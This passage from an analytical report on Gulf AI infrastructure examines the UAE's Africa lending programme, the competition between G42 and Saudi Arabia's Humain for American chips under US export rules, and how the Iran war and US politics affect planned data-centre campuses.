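Critics object that such loans serve the lender's own companies. ADEX lends only for Emirati products and services, so a borrower cannot use the money for an open tender. Global Trade Alert's *United Arab Emirates* (2025), an entry in an independent database of trade policies, classes the AI initiative as an export incentive for Emirati entities and as "certainly harmful". "Harmful" here means that a policy discriminates against foreign competitors, so the rating concerns the interests of Presight's rivals, not those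 of African borrowers.

Borrowers can lose too, if the lack of competition raises prices. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has long estimated that tying aid to the donor's suppliers adds 15–30% to the cost of goods. If the same held for export credit, a $90 million package like Angola's would cost $12–21 million more than in an open market. A low interest rate could make up for this, but the terms of the Angolan loan are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether it did.

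ADEX's defenders can point out that it has never hidden the arrangement. The National's article lists access to new markets for Emirati technology companies as a benefit, alongside development results that each project is supposed to measure. American, European and Chinese export-credit agencies work in much the same way. A finance minister needs to compare ADEX's offer with the others available, and for a national cloud platform there may be only one or two.

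The cost of depending on one supplier is harder to estimate. A government locked in to a supplier's cloud may have to accept its prices for maintenance and upgrades, even if the data centres are on the government's own soil. A borrower can protect itself by insisting on standard software, trained local staff and the right to change operators, but it has to negotiate those terms before it signs.

The UAE's wider role in Africa makes some people more suspicious of its offer. It says it invested $118.6 billion on the continent between 2020 and 2024, so $1 billion for AI adds little to its economic weight. More seriously, UN experts have described as credible the reports that it supplied weapons to the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group accused of mass atrocities in the Sudanese civil war that began in 2023. The UAE denies this and cites $784 million in aid to Sudan since the war started.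 Although the accusation does not make a data centre in Angola a bad purchase, it is a reason for caution about digital identity, one of the uses Al Hajeri proposed, because a foreign state with influence over the supplier might gain access to a register of the whole population.

Another objection is that computing is the wrong place to start. Africa Confidential argues that control of power, minerals and governance will decide how AI develops on the continent. An earlier UAE initiative addresses power, allocating $4.5 billion to help build 15 GW of clean generation in Africa by 2030. But that is $0.3 million per megawatt, well below the usual cost of a solar farm, so other investors would have to supply most of the money.

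Some experts would rather build smaller data centres close to their users. *Africa's AI Future Hinges On Smaller, Local Data Centres* (allAfrica, 2026) makes this case, using the Kenyan plan as a cautionary example. This approach is closer to what ADEX has financed before than to the plan for Olkaria. Akinwumi Adesina, a former president of the African Development Bank, has proposed a $10 billion fund under African control for AI and other new technology, as the core of a $50 billion effort, according to *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund to Put Africa at the Front* (Whitehead, 2026). Such a fund could let borrowers choose their suppliers, but it is only a proposal so far, while ADEX already lends.

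| Case | Documents behind it | Stage they prove | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | Letter of intent (February 2025), heads of terms (July 2025) | Named parties and a proposed site | Joint-venture contract, permits, financing |
| United Kingdom | Investment partnership (2021), later cooperation statements | Framework agreement | Any sum, company or site for AI |
| India | Government announcement (January 2026), company announcement (February 2026) | Named parties and a specified machine | Delivery, and whether data embassies will follow |
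| Africa: AI for Development | Launch announcement (November 2025) | Pledge with an agency in charge | Borrowers, projects, loan terms |
| Africa: Microsoft and G42 in Kenya | Letter of intent (May 2024) | Named parties and a site, then stalled | Guaranteed purchases, power, a binding contract |

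## Competition with Saudi Arabia's Humain for American chips and partners

Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-controlled AI company, wants the same American chips as G42 and works with some of the same American partners. In November 2025 the US government approved equal numbers of chips for the two companies on the same day. It has since given the UAE much easier access than Saudi Arabia. By late November 2026, there was no clear confirmation that any part of either country's largest campus was running.

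### How a Gulf buyer gets American chips

Exporting advanced AI chips to any country formally requires a licence from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). But according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), BIS enforces this only for certain groups of countries and for companies with headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Those groups have included the Gulf states but not France, so the campus at Fouju can currently receive Nvidia chips without a licence, even though an Emirati fund owns part of it.

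Licences to export American chips to the Gulf come with security conditions, meant mainly to keep Chinese entities from obtaining or using the chips. The Commerce Department has not published the conditions it set for G42 and Humain in 2025. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) urged it to publish them and to set a delivery timetable, because chips lose much of their value if they arrive after the next generation has come out.

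The UAE's conditions are better known because it signed a framework agreement on AI with the United States in May 2025. The UAE promised to prevent the diversion of chips and to help tighten the checks on who uses them, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). It also agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in American data centres, which the White House said at the time would be at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE.

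### From equal approvals to an Emirati lead

On 19 November 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce allowed each company to buy "the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips (GB300s)" (*Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) took "equivalent" to refer to computing power. If so, a chip faster than a GB300 would use up more of a company's allowance.

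Humain had said earlier that day that it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips. The approval covered 35,000, about 6% of that. At the Middle East Institute's estimate of roughly 500,000 chips per gigawatt of computing, 35,000 would fill about 70 MW. Humain's later figures imply more power per chip, or about 110 MW in total. Either way, G42's share could not have filled the first 200 MW of its new campus.

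gmt8press' *The United States has authorized the export of advanced American semiconductor products* (2025) put the value of 35,000 chips at about $1 billion. At that price Humain's 600,000 would cost some $17 billion, before any buildings or power lines.

The equality lasted less than eight months. On 10 July 2026 BIS exempted a list of buyers in the UAE from licences for AI chips, namely the UAE government, G42, its subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI). Both the recipient and every end user must be on the list. State-owned companies do not count as part of the government. MGX still needs licences, although BIS intends to review applications involving it favourably.

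BIS also moved the UAE into a group of close allies that can receive some military and dual-use goods without individual licences. Freifeld (2026) reported in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that the UAE is the only member of that group outside the international export-control regimes, and that Saudi Arabia is not a member. A former Commerce Department official told her that the rule had ended the administration's internal debate over supplying companies like G42.

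That may be too strong, because the exemption for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027. To keep it, they must "become U.S. companies" by then or apply again. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the rule does not define what becoming a US company means. It could require a new headquarters or new owners, and new owners would be a large concession for a company that Sheikh Tahnoon controls. Morgan Lewis expects the UAE rule to be the template if Washington extends similar treatment to other Gulf states, so Saudi Arabia may still catch up.

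### The 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi

The UAE will use the chips mainly in a 5 GW campus that G42 is building in Abu Dhabi and will operate with American companies. The campus's computing capacity is reserved for American hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and other approved cloud providers. In its announcement, the Commerce Department described the campus as a base for serving the nearly half of the world's population that lives within 3,200 km.

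Stargate UAE, the first 1 GW, is expected to cost $30 billion and is named after the American data-centre venture of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank. Construction began in 2025, and in late October 2026 the first 200 MW were still "expected to operate in 2026", according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). The other 4 GW are further off, and their design is changing because of the war with Iran.

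### Humain's plans, owners and partners

Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, hopes to make Saudi Arabia an AI power alongside the United States and China, according to Martin's *The 'Switzerland' of AI* (2026). The company plans more than 6 GW of computing capacity, حماد reported in September 2026. With the Saudi developer DataVolt, it has started building only the first 100 MW of a planned 1.5 GW campus at Oxagon, an industrial city on the Red Sea, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). A second 100 MW site, in Riyadh, had only reached the tender stage in October, with the contract estimated by MEED at $1 billion in *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026).

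Humain's most specific chip plan also dates from October 2026. It would add up to 84 MW of AI capacity and about 27,000 Nvidia GPUs, the processors that do most AI computing. Blackwell Ultra chips would come first, in late 2026, followed by the newer Vera Rubin generation in 2027. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) noted that Humain did not state a contract value. The 27,000 chips are 4.5% of the 600,000 that Humain had said a year earlier it wanted. They might fit within the November 2025 approval if Humain has used little of it and the newer chips do not count too heavily against its limit.

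Humain also buys from AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor. In May 2025 the two companies announced up to $10 billion of joint spending on 500 MW of AMD-based computing over five years, and they later planned a joint venture with the network equipment maker Cisco. A second supplier gives Humain some bargaining power, but AMD's advanced chips come under the same US export rules as Nvidia's.

Humain has some prospective customers. Elon Musk announced a 500 MW data centre for his company xAI in November 2025, and 50 MW of Humain's latest Nvidia plan is for an American customer that it has not named, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Telecompaper's *Nebius signs up for Humain, DataVolt project at Oxagon mega campus* reports that Nebius, an AI cloud company, would take up to 50 MW at Oxagon. That would fill up to half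 of the first phase, but the agreement is preliminary.

Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, set up Humain, and the state oil company Aramco owns 49% of it, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026). On 8 November 2026 Humain signed loans of up to $667 million with the kingdom's National Infrastructure Fund. Up to $293 million will pay for GPUs with an IT load of about 25 MW, and up to $373 million for substations and power lines that could eventually serve 1 GW. Nexithon Technologies sees this as a bet that grid connections will become scarcer than chips. The loans also turned just over half of a non-binding January framework into signed contracts, which is more than the UAE did with its Africa pledge in the first year.

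### The two countries compared

| Measure | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips approved in November 2025 | Equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s for G42 | The same for Humain |
| Access since July 2026 | No licence for the government, G42, Core42 and eight US companies | Licences still required |
| Chips delivered | No public total | No public total |
| Largest campus | 5 GW planned, first 200 MW due in 2026 | 1.5 GW planned, first 100 MW under construction |
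| Capacity running there | None confirmed | None confirmed |
| American partners and customers | OpenAI, Oracle, Microsoft, Nvidia, Cisco | xAI, Nvidia, AMD, Cisco, an unnamed customer |
| Money | $30 billion planned for the first 1 GW | Loans of up to $667 million, and $2.5 billion sought from investors |

The UAE is ahead on access and on the size of its first phase. The sums in the last row are not directly comparable, because the Emirati figure is a projected cost and the Saudi figure is for signed loans. But Humain needs outside investors for an initial $2.5 billion, while MGX alone has $49 billion in commitments from its investors, though it will spend much of that elsewhere.

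None of the companies has reported how many chips it has installed or how much power it uses, which limits any ranking. So far, the UAE's lead is mostly in permission to buy American chips.

### Whether they compete for a fixed supply

In November 2025 the US government approved chips for G42 and Humain with the same ceiling and conditions, and neither company had to wait for the other. This looks more like a political decision to treat two allies alike than a division of a fixed supply, in which each chip for Riyadh would be one fewer for Abu Dhabi. The July exemption for the UAE did not reduce Humain's allowance either. Press reports often present the two companies as rivals, and Bloomberg called Humain a "regional rival" in its report on the approvals.

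Demand for sites is also growing. OpenAI alone has announced plans for 20 GW of systems with Nvidia and the chipmaker Broadcom. *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer*, from AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed AI data centres in their local area. If part of the demand moves abroad, the UAE and Saudi Arabia could both fill their first buildings.

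The worldwide memory shortage nevertheless keeps chips scarce. In the July rule, BIS promised that Emirati access would not compromise data centre construction in the United States, which suggests officials worry about Gulf buyers competing with American ones. The UAE's 5 GW and Humain's 6 GW would together need about 5.5 million chips at the Middle East Institute's ratio, so the competition could become real if both plans advance at the same time.

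For now they compete more directly for customers and favourable terms, but companies can work with both. Nvidia supplies both countries, and xAI plans a Saudi data centre although it can also receive chips in the UAE without a licence.

### What investing abroad buys

There is strong evidence that investing in the United States helps the UAE get chips. When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the July exemption in *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), it said that the UAE had reaffirmed its promise of "matching investments" in American AI infrastructure. The rule cites more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States across all sectors. The UAE's ambassador also connected investment with chips in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization* (2025), where he welcomed the chip approval and in the next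 paragraph listed Emirati investments in American data centres, energy and chipmaking.

Investment alone cannot explain the UAE's exemption, because Saudi Arabia has promised the United States nearly $1 trillion and did not receive one. BIS cited military cooperation first, including Emirati support in the war with Iran, and The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war* describes the easing as a reward for that support. The UAE's investment promise seems to have been a condition of the deal, and its support in the war seems to be why the terms improved. BIS's announcement does not give a sum, a deadline or a list of projects for the matching investments, so outsiders cannot check whether the UAE has made them.

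Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, has a less flattering explanation for the rule. She said the Emirati royal behind G42 and MGX had secretly bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. MGX also used the company's stablecoin, a digital token pegged to the dollar, for its $2 billion investment in the crypto exchange Binance, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). These dealings create an obvious conflict of interest, but they do not prove that the money changed the rule, since the administration also had security reasons to favour the UAE. Warren has called for the commerce secretary to testify.

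There is no comparable evidence for the investments in France and Africa, which none of the American announcements about chips mentions. Humain has not publicly made a pledge on the scale of the French campus to any country other than the United States, where its deal with AMD included plans for computing centres, and it has no publicly announced equivalent of the Africa programme. It still received the same number of chips as G42 in November 2025. Saudi Arabia mostly tries to attract foreign companies and investors to the kingdom, while the UAE also builds abroad.

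The UAE has other reasons to invest in France and Africa. A share in the Fouju campus gives MGX a stake in computing capacity that does not depend on a US licence, and MGX may earn a return from tenants' rents. The investment also strengthens an old alliance with France, which has a military base in Abu Dhabi. In Africa, ADEX's loans create sales for Emirati companies. In October 2026, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, presented AI services as a possible export business, and governments that already use Emirati systems would be natural customers.

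African projects might still help the UAE indirectly in Washington. The Middle East Institute argues that Gulf data centres can spread American technology to Africa and Asia before Chinese suppliers get there, and the Commerce Department has said that the Abu Dhabi campus could serve the Global South. An Emirati loan that put Nvidia chips in an African ministry would suit that policy. But this reasoning rests on shared interests, and there is no sign that American officials have granted chips in exchange for such projects.

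The UAE has so far gained modest influence over the host countries. Kenya's government would not guarantee the purchases that Microsoft and G42 wanted. In France, the UAE's power over the campus depends on a shareholders' agreement that is not public.

### The war with Iran and the Saudi–Emirati dispute

The war that began in February 2026 brought the UAE closer to Washington but made the country a riskier place for data centres. Iranian attacks in March damaged two Amazon Web Services sites in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April Iran's armed forces published a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target. The campus is near an air base that hosts American troops.

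The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story based on six unnamed people, reports that the Emirati authorities will probably keep the first phase where it is, with added protection, and spread the rest of the 5 GW across the country. They are also considering air defences, blast-resistant concrete, underground halls and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside mountains. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned and that it kept the details under review. The two accounts are compatible if "as planned" refers to the first phase. Reuters could not establish how the changes would affect costs or timing, but a dispersed campus needs several grid connections instead of one, and underground halls would probably be expensive.

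Humain says its plans are also on schedule despite the war. Oxagon is much farther from Iran than Abu Dhabi, which may reassure nervous tenants, though Riyadh has less of that advantage. Nvidia has not withdrawn from either country. In October it said its plans for the region had not changed, according to *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict* (Combs, 2026).

The war also weakens G42's case for data embassies in Abu Dhabi and gives the UAE a new reason to own computing capacity in Europe, out of range of most Iranian missiles. The UAE made its French pledge a year before the fighting, so this cannot have been the original motive.

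Saudi Arabia and the UAE had meanwhile fallen out over Yemen, where they backed rival factions. In December 2025 Saudi aircraft bombed a shipment at the port of Mukalla that Riyadh described as Emirati military aid for separatists. The UAE denied that the shipment contained weapons and withdrew its remaining forces from Yemen. The quarrel makes a shared Gulf network of data centres less likely, but it has had no clear effect on chip approvals. The two countries received equal approvals a month before the bombing, and the UAE pulled ahead a little over six months after it, for reasons that BIS connected with Iran, not Yemen.

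### The uncertainties of November 2026

Jensen Huang, the Nvidia chief executive who led its Gulf sales, lost his position in mid-November. Two analysts who spoke to Hancock (2026), in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk*, agreed that existing contracts were probably safe but differed on what comes next. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute thought the deals with G42 and Humain would lose some momentum but keep the same direction, because they rest on agreements between governments. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment expected Nvidia to become more cautious, with closer checks on who uses its chips and fewer big announcements. Humain has more to lose if he is right, since it has yet to secure most of the 600,000 chips it wants and needs a licence for each batch.

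The affair also helped members of Congress who want tighter controls. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, both called for chip controls in the annual defence bill. One proposal, the Chip Security Act, would require a way to verify where exported chips are. This would add a compliance task for Gulf buyers without banning sales to them. The executive branch decides on licences, so Congress would have to change the law to block a particular Gulf deal.

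President Trump's position is less clear. Combs (2026), in *Trump says Jensen Huang deserves 'second chance'*, reported that on 20 November he said Huang deserved a second chance and reaffirmed his support for data centres. He also threatened to tax companies that build them abroad. MEED's *Trump tax threat clouds Gulf data centre outlook* (2026) treated this as a new risk to $153 billion of planned projects in the region. Essaid (2026), in *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity*, argued instead that uncertainty in the United States could give Gulf technology companies an advantage.

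MEED's reading is more convincing for the large campuses. Gulf companies might own more of the market if American ones built less abroad, but capacity at the Abu Dhabi campus is reserved mainly for American hyperscalers, and Humain's largest announced customer is xAI. The threat could extend to France, because most of the interest in the plots at Fouju has come from American companies, and a tax on building abroad would give them a reason to build at home.
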